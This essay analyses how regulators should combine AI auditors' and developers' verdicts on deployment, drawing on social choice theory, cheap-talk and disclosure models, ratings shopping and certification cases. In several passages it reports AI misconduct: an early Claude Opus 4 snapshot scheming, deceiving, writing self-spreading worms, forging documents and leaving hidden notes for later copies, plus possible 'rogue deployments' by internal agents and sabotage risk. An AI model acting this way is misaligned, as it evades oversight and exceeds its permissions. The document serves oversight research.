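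The reviewers' most damaging objection is to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Google DeepMind supported the claim by saying that ordinary oversight prevents human employees from causing such harm, but the reviewers found counterexamples that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, an error in newly installed software made the trading firm Knight Capital send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

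These were accidents, so they show only that ordinary controls can let a very harmful change through. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's update is the better counterexample, because a saboteur with the same access could presumably have made a change just as harmful.

Barrett and colleagues also graded the evidence on a five-step scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They thought the tests moderately confirmed that Gemini did badly on the tasks tested, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. They considered likelihood ratios but published no numbers, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. Two reviewers did this weighing and found that it improved their understanding, though its results were not directly useful.

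The reviewers found the published argument inadequate by the standards for a deployment decision, though it was unclear to them whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. Their review does not show that Gemini could scheme successfully. A decision-maker should record the safety case's conclusion as "not established" and look for other evidence.

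Google DeepMind's argument also shows that voting on the conclusion can be the less cautious choice. Suppose that severe harm does require both abilities. One auditor thinks Gemini lacks stealth but has situational awareness, a second thinks the reverse, and a third thinks it has both. Two of the three conclude that it can't cause severe harm, so a vote on the conclusion clears it. But two of the three also think it has stealth, and two think it has situational awareness, so a vote on the premises blocks it. The two auditors who called the model safe did so for incompatible reasons. If each is right about the ability the model has, then it has both, and they are wrong to call it safe.

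Combining verdicts claim by claim requires claims that are precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Anthropic's numbered claims are at least structured, but many of them use terms like "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", and two auditors could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether those words fit.

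### Degrees, categories, probabilities and conditions

Many of these difficulties come from forcing a complicated opinion into a yes or a no. In its August report, Anthropic also assessed whether it had met an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's policy sets the threshold at overall progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Around the start of November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thought METR's findings showed that the company already had. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from that assessment had several plausible interpretations. A speed-up of 1.9 times would be almost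 as worrying as one of 2.1 times, but only the second meets the threshold. An estimated range would give the decision-maker more information than a yes or a no.

Alcantud and de Andrés Calle's *The problem of collective identity in a fuzzy environment* extends the theory of qualification to opinions expressed as degrees between 0 and 1. Suppose three auditors give a system 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and its developer gives it 1. Under the paper's version of the liberal rule, the system gets the developer's own score, 1. Taking the lowest opinion gives 0.3, and the average is 0.75. The paper's majoritarian rule gives a score of 1 whenever the opinions add up to more than half the number of opinions, so this system would get 1. Weighted averages can account for expertise. Another family of rules weights scores by rank, so a panel could give extra weight to the lowest score. Using degrees also offers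 a way around an impossibility theorem of Kasher and Rubinstein, under which only dictatorship satisfies a few mild conditions.

Auditors' scores need a clear meaning before anyone averages them. A score of 0.8 could mean that the system meets four fifths of the requirements, or that there is an 80% chance it is safe. In the first case, the unmet fifth might include an essential safeguard, and high scores elsewhere shouldn't make up for its absence.

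Averaging probabilities can also give the wrong answer. If two auditors on the running panel each find nothing wrong, each would put the chance that the system is unsafe at 2.4%. If their errors are independent, the two findings together lower that chance to 0.55%, but the average is still 2.4%. The average would be right if both auditors had used exactly the same evidence, so the decision-maker has to know what evidence each one used.

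A panel may instead choose between several categories, such as public release, release to vetted users and no release. As explained earlier, only the liberal rule then satisfies a few axioms, and under it the developer would choose its own category. One of those axioms requires the decision about each category to depend only on who chose it. *Multinary group identification* acknowledges that this axiom is inappropriate for ordered categories. In its example, a club has ordinary and honorary members, and a vote for honorary membership should also count in favour of ordinary membership. Similarly, an auditor who would allow public release presumably accepts release to vetted users.

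The paper also describes consent rules with a default. A candidate gets the category it claims if enough members agree, and otherwise gets a category fixed in advance. Suppose a developer asks for release to vetted users, and the three auditors choose public release, vetted users and no release. If the rule requires three votes for that exact category, the request fails because only the developer and one auditor chose it. But three of the four parties would allow at least that much access, so it is better to count all of them. The panel could then require more votes for each wider release, for example two auditors for vetted users and all three for the public.

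An auditor who says "yes, if the company monitors all internal use" has approved the system only with that monitoring. METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% of use to nearly all, but did not make its verdict depend on this. If one auditor requires monitoring, a second requires stronger filters and a third requires neither, only a version with both has three approvals, so the current system does not have all three. Somebody also has to verify before release that the developer has met the conditions. Some conditions may conflict, as when one auditor wants the company to store every conversation and another wants it to delete them all.

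### Verdicts on one version

Developers change both their systems and their arguments while auditors work, so auditors need to record the date of each verdict and the version it covers. Anthropic revised its sabotage report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR assessed the 3 March version in a second document, also titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The revisions let METR drop two significant objections and six minor ones, but METR still recommends its first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Readers can learn more about the final argument from the second review, but less about how much outside help the developer needed.

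Some verdicts are meant to cover later systems. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an argument that Anthropic intended to apply to Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and future models within a stated scope. Such a scope is useful if it lists the facts on which the verdict depends. METR complained that the report on Opus 4.6 had dropped the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If one did, sabotage at that company would become a more serious possibility, even though the model was unchanged.

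The version tested mattered most clearly in 2025, when Apollo Research evaluated an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. According to the system card Anthropic published with the model that May, the snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it inside or outside the company. The snapshot had tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic replied that the snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that it had since largely corrected the problem. Anthropic was confident from its own similar tests that the finished model behaved roughly like others already in use, and it released the model.

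Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot and gave no verdict on the released model. In the running example, that difference can decide the outcome. Suppose two auditors and the developer approve the final version, and the third auditor objected only to an earlier one. The chance that the system is unsafe is 0.5% if the old objection is ignored, which is low enough to deploy, but 3.8% if it is counted in full, which is too high. The actual risk depends on whether the correction worked, and if only the developer has checked that, its self-assessment has in effect replaced the auditor's objection. A decision-maker should therefore let an objection stand until an outsider, preferably the auditor who made it, has tested the corrected version.

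## When the developer's self-assessment deserves weight

Apollo Research objected to an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic answered with results from its own tests. Outsiders then had to decide how far to trust a developer's word about its own product. The two main arguments for trusting it more than an auditor's are that the developer knows the system best and that it will have to answer for any harm the system does. Both arguments treat the self-assessment as evidence, unlike the argument that a developer has a right to decide.

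### What the developer knows

A developer's staff have watched the system change over months of training and have seen failures that never appeared in a report. Brundage and colleagues grant that a company's statements may draw on substantial inside information. But they also describe a conflict of interest. The company that decides whether release is safe also wants to release quickly, and its safety team may come under pressure to narrow its tests or sign off early.

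Inside knowledge has limits too. Developers may not foresee what outsiders will do with a system, and people who have worked on it together for a year may stop voicing doubts. Brundage and colleagues point out that pre-release testing by UK AISI and its American counterpart found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

The developer can also share most of what it knows without having a vote. Auditors can read its test results and interview its engineers, and what they learn will affect their own verdicts. The developer's knowledge is therefore mainly a reason to give auditors access. The decision-maker needs the developer's verdict only for knowledge that nobody can write down or explain, such as an experienced engineer's sense that something is off.

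### What the developer stands to lose

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares liability and safety regulation as ways of controlling risk. A company usually knows more about its own activities than a regulator does, which favours letting it decide and making it pay for any harm. This works badly if the company can't pay for all the harm, or if its victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

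Suppose that releasing a safe system brings a benefit of $1 billion, all of which goes to the developer, and that releasing an unsafe one does $99 billion of harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would refuse any system with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe, like the decision-maker in the running example. But if the developer owns only $10 billion and can't lose more than that, its limit rises to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If victims can also prove their case only half the time, the limit is about 17%. Even an honest yes from this developer would mean only that it considers the risk worth taking for itself.

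Insurance could cover larger claims, but Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether. A developer also risks its reputation, though some of the damage may fall on its rivals. After one Chinese producer sold contaminated baby formula in 2008, consumers distrusted Chinese milk products in general for at least a decade. Reputational risk also does little to deter harms that nobody can trace to a particular system.

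### Statements that nobody can check

Suppose a developer wants its system released whether or not it is safe, and loses nothing by saying it is safe. If saying so made release more likely, the developer would always say it, and the decision-maker would learn nothing from it. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk can still carry some information if the two sides' interests partly overlap. In an AI version of its best-known example, a developer knows how wide a release its evidence justifies, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (unrestricted), with all values equally likely. The regulator wants exactly that release, and the developer wants one that is wider by 0.1. If the regulator took the developer's number at face value, a developer whose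 evidence justified 0.5 would say 0.6. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would then add more, and eventually the regulator could learn nothing from the numbers.

The developer can still send one of two vague messages, "narrow" or "wide". The regulator responds to "narrow" with a release of 0.15 and to "wide" with one of 0.65. A developer whose evidence justifies 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no preference between the messages. Developers below 0.3 prefer "narrow" and those above it prefer "wide". Each response is the average release justified in the group that sends that message, so neither side has a reason to change. When the gap between the release the developer wants and the one its evidence justifies is 0.1, no more precise exchange is stable. When the gap is 0.25 or more, the developer can convey nothing.

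In this model, the developer knows the right answer exactly but still can't communicate it. This seriously weakens the argument from knowledge, because knowing more doesn't make a developer's unsupported claims more credible.

### Evidence that others can check

A developer's self-assessment deserves more weight when it includes evidence the developer can't fake, such as test results that an auditor can reproduce. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a decision-maker can learn a great deal from someone who can present such evidence, even if that person only wants approval, because the decision-maker can infer that any evidence withheld is unfavorable.

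Suppose a developer has measured how often attackers get past its safeguards, and the rate is 1%, 5%, 20% or 50%, all equally likely. If no developer published its rate, a regulator would assume the average, 19%. Developers at 1% and 5% would therefore gain by publishing. The regulator would then infer that a silent developer was at 20% or 50%, an average of 35%, so a developer at 20% would publish too. Only a developer at 50% has no reason to publish, so the regulator can infer that any developer that stays silent is at 50%.

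This argument can fail if the regulator doesn't know whether the evidence exists. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer has run the test. A developer at 50% can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran it, and the regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is about 25%. If a bad result could later be used in court, the developer may prefer not to test.

Publishing details of a test may also help attackers or competitors. A busy regulator may not notice what is missing. A developer that runs many tests can also choose which to report. Suppose it runs five independent tests, each as accurate as an auditor on the running panel, and publishes only the best result. An unsafe system will produce at least one clean result 67% of the time. A clean result then multiplies the odds of safety by about 1.5, compared with 4.5 for a single test. A regulator can prevent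 much of this by choosing the tests in advance and requiring the developer to report every result.

### When the developer says no

A developer's self-assessment is more credible when it concludes that the system should not be deployed, because that conclusion usually costs the developer money. American courts use similar reasoning when they accept certain second-hand statements that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true.

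Admissions within a favourable assessment also deserve attention. If a developer says a system is fit to deploy but adds that its monitoring misses a third of attacks, the decision-maker has more reason to believe the admission than the favourable verdict.

A developer's admission of a problem with its model is good evidence only if the admission goes against the developer's interests, which is not always the case. A company might call a model too dangerous to release when it really lacks the computing capacity to serve customers, or because the claim makes the model sound powerful. It might also admit a small fault to seem candid while hiding a large one.

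### How reliable a yes would have to be

In the opening example, the auditors' two clearances and one objection leave the odds of safety at 22.8, below the 99 the decision-maker requires. The developer's yes can change the decision only if it multiplies the odds by at least 99/22.8 ≈ 4.35.

Let *r* be the share of unsafe systems to which the developer says yes. Since it says yes to 99% of safe systems, its yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/*r*. This ratio is at least 4.35 only if *r* is at most 0.99/4.35, or about 23%. The developer on the panel in the running example says yes to 90% of unsafe systems, so its yes has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, which is far too low to change the decision.

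The same calculation gives the limit for other verdicts:

| Auditors' verdicts | Odds of safety before the developer's verdict | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest *r* at which the system qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 820 | none | any |
| Two yes, one no | 22.8 | 4.35 | 23% |
| No auditors | 9 | 11 | 9% |
| One yes, two no | 0.63 | 156 | 0.6% |

The 23% limit also depends on how bad a false clearance is. Someone who considered a false clearance 50 times as bad as a false block, instead of 99 times, could accept a yes from a developer that approved up to 45% of unsafe systems. Both limits assume that the developer's errors are independent of the auditors'. If the auditors relied on the developer's report, the developer's yes has to be more reliable than these limits require.

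A developer can approve an unsafe system because it missed the danger, or because it found the danger and approved the system anyway. Suppose its safety team misses 20% of unsafe systems, as each auditor on the panel does. To approve fewer than 23% of unsafe systems overall, the developer would have to reject more than 96% of those its team identified as unsafe. If the team missed more than 23%, the developer would exceed that limit even if it always reported the team's findings honestly.

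A regulator could measure the developer's skill by giving its team models with planted faults. That wouldn't measure the developer's honesty, because it loses nothing by rejecting a model it never meant to sell. Real cases would be better evidence, but they are few. To show with 95% confidence that *r* is below 23%, the regulator would need at least 12 cases of unsafe systems, and the developer would have to have rejected all of them.

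### Why the rate may rise when the yes counts

Suppose a developer built up such a record and approved only 20% of unsafe systems. The decision-maker could then switch from the consent rule f(4,1), which requires approval from the developer and all three auditors, to f(3,1), which requires approval from the developer and two auditors. Among 1,000 systems, the new rule would block 34 safe ones instead of 250 and clear about two unsafe ones. At 99 to one, f(3,1) would be the better rule.

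But the developer would have built its record while its approval hardly affected the decision. If a developer knows its system is unsafe and approves it anyway, the system is accepted only 0.8% of the time under f(4,1), because all three auditors have to miss the danger. Under f(3,1), that chance rises to 10.4%. If release is worth $1 billion to the developer, an expected penalty of just over $8 million makes lying unprofitable under f(4,1). Under f(3,1), the expected penalty has to exceed $104 million, which requires a fine of more than $1 billion if only one false statement in ten is discovered.

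If the developer then approved 90% of unsafe systems, f(3,1) would clear more than nine unsafe systems per 1,000 instead of two. The decision-maker might not find out until one of those systems caused harm.

A developer with a good record has more to lose by lying, because it would lose the easier rule for its later systems too. This should help keep an established company honest about ordinary releases, but it is a weak restraint on a company that is close to bankruptcy or thinks its next release will decide who dominates the market.

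Other measures can make it harder for a company to declare a system ready for deployment when its staff know it isn't. The safety team could report to the board instead of to the managers responsible for the launch, and a named executive could sign the assessment. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies are less likely to make misleading statements if their employees can safely contradict them to a government agency.

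### Penalties for misdescribing the conditions of use

Penalties work best when someone can later check a statement against the facts. deVadoss analyses one such statement, the developer's description of how people will use its system. The auditor tests the system on different kinds of task in the proportions the developer declares, so the developer can improve its result by overstating the share of easy tasks.

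Suppose half of the questions people ask a chatbot are about cooking, where it fails 1% of the time, and half are about medicines, where it fails 11% of the time. Its true failure rate is 6%, above a limit of 5%. If the developer declares that 70% of questions will be about cooking, the audit will produce an estimated failure rate of about 4%.

deVadoss proposes to compare the declaration with real use after release. Each real task produces a score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the declared shares and what happened, counting 1 for the kind of task that came up and 0 for every other kind. The developer pays the average score multiplied by a weight, λ. On average, the true shares give the smallest penalty. In the chatbot example, declaring 70% instead of 50% costs an extra (0.2² + 0.2²)λ = 0.08λ.

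Let *V* be the value of certification to the developer, *C* the number of kinds of task, and *p*ₘₐₓ and *p*ₘᵢₙ the highest and lowest failure rates among them. A developer won't pay more than *V* in extra penalties, since it can't gain more than that by lying. deVadoss uses this to prove that the true failure rate can exceed the declared one by at most

½(*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ)√(*CV*/λ).

To halve this bound, a regulator has to quadruple λ.

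No finite penalty ensures exact honesty if even a slight misstatement improves the chance of certification. If the honest figure is 50% cooking, declaring 60% instead of 70% halves the lie but cuts the extra penalty by three quarters, to 0.02λ. As the lie shrinks, the penalty falls faster than the benefit, so some small lie always leaves the developer better off, and the regulator can only make the lies small enough to tolerate.

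deVadoss simulated 500 cases with eight kinds of task each, failure rates between 1% and 12%, and audits of 400 tests against a 5% limit. Without a penalty, misdescribing the conditions of use raised the probability of certification from 0.023 to 0.48. In the 421 cases where the true failure rate was above the limit, the probability of an undeserved certificate rose from 0.002 to 0.457. When λ was ten times the value of certification, that probability fell back to 0.0021, although the developer still misstated the shares in about 12% of cases. The general bound is much less reassuring than the simulations. With these numbers, it allows a hidden excess of up to 4.9 percentage points.

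Like deVadoss's results on sealed audits, these results are synthetic. The method also needs someone other than the developer, such as a cloud platform, to see how people use the system. It doesn't help with claims such as "the model has no hidden goals", which ordinary use might not test for years.

### Boeing's delegated certification

Aviation has a well-documented case of a regulator relying on a manufacturer's own staff. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. According to Brundage and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had gradually delegated so much work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys 39% perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

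The investigations focused on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that Boeing failed to submit certification documents about changes to MCAS, including one that greatly increased its power to lower the nose. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about that change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

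According to the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, Boeing and the FAA had nevertheless followed the established certification process, but limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure were harsher in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blaming Boeing's engineering assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

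This aircraft's certification illustrates how disclosure can fail. Evaluators can hold an omission against a manufacturer only if they know something is missing, and the FAA's certification engineers apparently didn't. One aircraft can't show how often delegated certification fails, though, and commercial aviation has an exceptional safety record overall.

### Self-declared and certified products

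In the European Union, manufacturers of many electrical goods can test a product themselves, declare that it meets the rules and apply the CE mark. Some of the most alarming figures about such products come from the TIC Council, which has an interest in the result. Intertek (2023) describes it as an association of 100 testing, inspection and certification companies. In 2022, the council ran a study of self-declared electrical products from shops in seven EU countries. According to Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), an independent laboratory found that 85 of the 120 products did not meet the standards and that 28 had dangerous faults.

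BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU* adds that the share of products with dangerous faults had risen from 17% to 23% in ten years. The Council's members would gain business if Europe required outside certification. Neither account mentions testing certified products for comparison.

Government regulators have less to gain from such results. Health Canada's *Consensus paper* describes charger tests by the American, Canadian and Mexican authorities. Every uncertified USB charger model failed several tests, and those with only a CE mark did as badly as those with no mark. But the authorities concentrated on uncertified chargers, so the tests can't show how much better certified ones would have done.

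A later Canadian project allows a rough comparison. Health Canada's *Archived Cyclical Enforcement Project 2019-2020* lists 56 USB chargers that the agency tested for electric strength. One failed among the 21 with a certification mark that the certifier had not disowned, compared with nine among the 35 that had either no mark or an unauthorised one. If certification made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about one time in 20. However, inspectors had picked chargers that looked likely to have problems, and electric strength was only one of the tests required for certification.

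The certifier had not authorised the marks on 23 of the 44 marked chargers, so buyers who trusted those marks were unknowingly relying on the seller's word.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) considered and rejected supplier self-declaration for workplace electrical equipment. Its *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) cites European authorities' tests of 226 lamps, 72% of which failed at least one technical requirement. The authorities had chosen lamps partly because of earlier problems with them, and warned that the results were not a reliable estimate for the whole market.

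OSHA also compared injury rates from electrical faults in equipment. In 2005, these faults injured about 0.46 per 100,000 workers in the United States and 0.87 in the EU, but OSHA acknowledged that the figures were not directly comparable. It found no valid data on whether certified equipment was safer than self-declared equipment. It objected to self-declaration mainly because authorities find faulty products only after they are on sale.

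Checking products on sale is expensive too. IFIA (2018), a trade federation of certifiers, cites a 2008 estimate by OSHA that self-declaration would cost the agency about $360 million a year. Its existing system of outside laboratories cost it about $1 million, not counting what manufacturers pay the laboratories.

Self-declared and certified products also differ in other ways, which could bias a simple comparison between them. The UK government's *Third party certification schemes for construction products in the United Kingdom* (2026) reports that certification is most common where safety concerns are greatest, as with fire safety products, while self-declaration is more common for lower-risk products. This could make certification look less useful than it is. But if careful manufacturers are more willing to pay for a certificate, the comparison could make certification look more useful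 than it is.

This evidence is a good reason to distrust declarations that nobody checks, but we can't calculate *r* from it. The studies measure how many self-declared products are faulty, and we would also need to know how many faulty products the manufacturers had found and kept off the market.

### A vote, a precondition or a set of claims

If the self-assessment counts as a vote, the developer's approval can offset an auditor's objection. Suppose the decision-maker for the running panel stops requiring approval from all three auditors and instead requires it from any three of the four parties. The panel will then block about 27 safe systems per 1,000 instead of 244, but will clear 9.4 unsafe ones instead of 0.8. If clearing an unsafe system does 99 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the total harm from errors roughly triples. Having a vote also gives the developer the strongest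 reason to approve a system when it shouldn't.

A decision-maker can instead make the developer's declaration that the system is fit a *precondition* for deployment. Without that declaration, the auditors' approval has no effect, but no number of declarations can replace an auditor's approval. EU rules for high-risk products work this way. As Brundage and colleagues describe them, the manufacturer takes legal responsibility for its declaration, and an accredited outside body must also review the design and test the product.

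Under this arrangement, a developer has to say yes to get its system released, so its yes carries little information. Requiring it is still useful because it makes a particular company responsible for a statement that others may later prove false. A no blocks release, and is usually credible. But employees with doubts may keep quiet if a no would end the project, so the developer should be able to state its reservations without withdrawing the system.

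Auditors can learn most from a self-assessment when it is a set of claims to check. The developer gives its reasons and the supporting evidence, and the auditors test them. This uses the developer's knowledge without requiring anyone to trust its overall verdict. But auditors can't always check everything. If four of a developer's 20 claims are false, an auditor who checks five at random will find at least one false claim 72% of the time. If only one is false, the chance is 25%. Auditors should therefore check every claim that the conclusion depends on and sample only from the rest.

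Brundage and colleagues warn that checking a company's claims achieves little if the claims are trivial, so auditors should also judge the company against outside standards. A developer may also leave out a danger it hasn't thought of or would rather not mention, so auditors need time to run tests of their own choosing.

A decision-maker can combine the last two arrangements by requiring the developer to declare its system fit for deployment and to support the declaration with claims that auditors can test. Only a developer with a long enough record of rejecting its own unsafe systems should also get a vote. The decision-maker should then keep checking that record, because having a vote gives the developer more reason to approve its own systems.

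## Who chooses and pays the auditors

A developer that has no vote can still control the result by choosing the auditors. The calculations for the running panel assume that the decision-maker sees the verdict of every auditor who examined the system. A developer that picks its own auditors can consult extra ones and withhold some of their verdicts, or drop an auditor who is about to object. The decision-maker then sees a biased sample of verdicts, even if the rule for combining them is sound.

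### Publishing only the favourable verdicts

Suppose the decision-maker clears a system once three auditors and the developer have approved it. Each auditor in the running example approves an unsafe system with probability 0.2, so the first three auditors all approve an unsafe system only 0.8% of the time. But the developer can keep hiring auditors with the same error rates, keep any objections secret, and stop when it has three approvals. For an unsafe system, this takes 3/0.2 = 15 auditors on average.

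| Auditors the developer can consult | Unsafe system gets at least three approvals | Chance that a system with three published approvals and the developer's yes is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.59% |
| 7 | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 32.2% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 79.4% | 7.4% |

In every row, the decision-maker sees the same four approvals and, not knowing about the other auditors, puts the risk at 0.11%. Even if no auditor is dishonest or lenient, the true risk is already above the 1% limit with seven auditors. As the number of auditors grows, it approaches 9.2%, the risk of a system that only the developer has approved.

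A developer can also lower the calculated risk by dropping an auditor. In the opening example, two auditors approve and one objects, which leaves a 3.8% chance that the system is unsafe. If the developer ends the objecting auditor's audit before the auditor reports, and nobody else knows that it began, the decision-maker will calculate a risk of 0.5% and accept the system.

### Adding and removing voters

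Yang and Dimitrov study this kind of manipulation for the consent rules. An outsider who wants certain candidates to qualify can add voters from a pool, remove voters, or partition the group. In a partition, the outsider splits the group in two, each half decides which of its own members qualify, and only those members judge one another in a second round. The numbers *s* and *t* stay the same throughout. A rule is *immune* to an operation if the operation can never make a failing candidate qualify.

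| Rule | Adding voters | Removing voters | Partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(1,1) | immune | immune | immune |
| f(s,1), *s* at least 2 | not immune | immune | immune |
| f(1,t), *t* at least 2 | immune | not immune | not immune |
| f(s,t), both at least 2 | not immune | not immune | not immune |

Under f(1,1), only a candidate's opinion of itself counts, so changing the other voters has no effect. Under f(s,1), a candidate fails if it disapproves of itself or has fewer than *s* approvals. Adding voters can give it more approvals, but removing or separating voters can't. Under f(1,t), a candidate fails only if it disapproves of itself and at least *t* members, itself included, disapprove of it. Adding voters can't reduce the number of disapprovals.

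A developer can't manipulate the liberal rule by choosing its auditors, because auditors have no influence under that rule, so its immunity is not a reason to use it for AI systems.

A developer that wants its system released approves it, so only *s*, the number of approvals required, matters. Under any consent rule, the developer can then gain only by adding auditors, not by removing or partitioning them. But this depends on *s* being a fixed number. If every auditor on the panel must approve instead, adding auditors can't help the developer, but removing the only one who objects does. Under majority rule, either adding or removing auditors can help. A decision-maker therefore has to fix the list of auditors as well as the number of approvals.

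For many of the rules that are not immune, Yang and Dimitrov prove that finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Junker (2022), in *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification*, infers that such a rule offers "at least some protection". It offers none to a panel of four, because a laptop could check all the options in a fraction of a second. There are eight ways to choose which of three auditors to remove, eight ways to split four members into two groups, and 1,350 ways to add between one and three auditors from a pool of 20.

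Adding voters is also easy when the outsider cares about only one candidate, because any voter who approves that candidate helps. The developer's main difficulty is not knowing how an auditor will vote, and a private trial audit solves that.

### Ratings shopping

Companies that sell bonds have long chosen and paid the agencies that rate those bonds. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that this can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. In its model, a seller can obtain several ratings and choose which to publish. When the asset is simple, the agencies nearly agree, and the seller publishes every rating because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. Ratings of a complex asset differ more, so the seller gains by publishing only the best one, and investors who don't allow for this selection pay too much.

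The size of the effect depends on how much honest auditors disagree. If three auditors score a system and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the truth. On a scale of 100, a developer that reports only the best score therefore gains an average of 0.85 points if the standard deviation is one point, and 8.5 points if it is ten.

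The theory therefore predicts that developers will shop among auditors more when the system is a general-purpose frontier model than when it is a program that does one task with an agreed test. It also complicates the earlier advice to hire auditors who use different methods. Together, such auditors catch more dangers, but they disagree more often, so a developer that can hide verdicts gains more from hiding them.

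*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models credit rating agencies that may inflate a rating to win business. Concern for their reputations restrains the agencies, but less so in a boom, when few bonds fail and many investors take ratings at face value. A single agency can serve investors better than two competing ones, because a seller who dislikes one competitor's rating can go to the other. Bolton and his co-authors recommend that sellers pay before they know the rating and that agencies publish every rating they produce.

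Many AI auditors are nonprofits that take no fee from the developer, so the argument about winning business applies to them less directly. Skreta and Veldkamp's argument still applies in full, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying the raters for a good result.

### What auditors depended on in 2026

Few organisations can audit a frontier model. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the funding and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such organisations that had twelve members at the time. Many members shared funders from the effective altruism movement, and people had moved among the members and the developers. One METR board member, for instance, had been a founding adviser at Transluce, and the head of another member organisation had advised OpenAI on policy. These ties are a reason not to treat the members' verdicts as fully independent,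 though they don't show that any verdict was wrong. Donors who worry about catastrophic AI might even prefer auditors who are too strict.

Auditors also need the developer's permission to do the work. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the model may have been in use inside the company for months. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the access of an employee. In November OpenAI chose four organisations and decided what they could see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four are good ones, but that their access falls short of Altman's promise.

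METR took no money for its November assessment of Anthropic but accepted free tokens (model usage that a customer would pay for), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR lists five large developers that have given it access and tokens. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, Accenture, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. When announcing the arrangement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better but said that neither source existed yet.

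On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to accept no reward that depends on their findings and to have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, a condition Accenture clearly does not meet.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents in most detail how a developer's cooperation can affect an audit. As described earlier, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each leave silently. The terms also covered what happened to the findings:

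- The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.
- Each company could remove or anonymise its own non-public information. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several details that supported its main claims disappeared without a specific note.
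- Each company received a draft a week before publication. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments.

METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, including the unflattering finding that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's dependence on the companies seems to have affected the details more than the main finding, though readers can't check what it left out.

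Only some later terms were better. Anthropic still had the veto mentioned earlier over METR's October review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions and expected different terms in future. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the six METR evaluators who then moved into Anthropic can publish without a veto. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether the findings depended on the missing evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers catch up.

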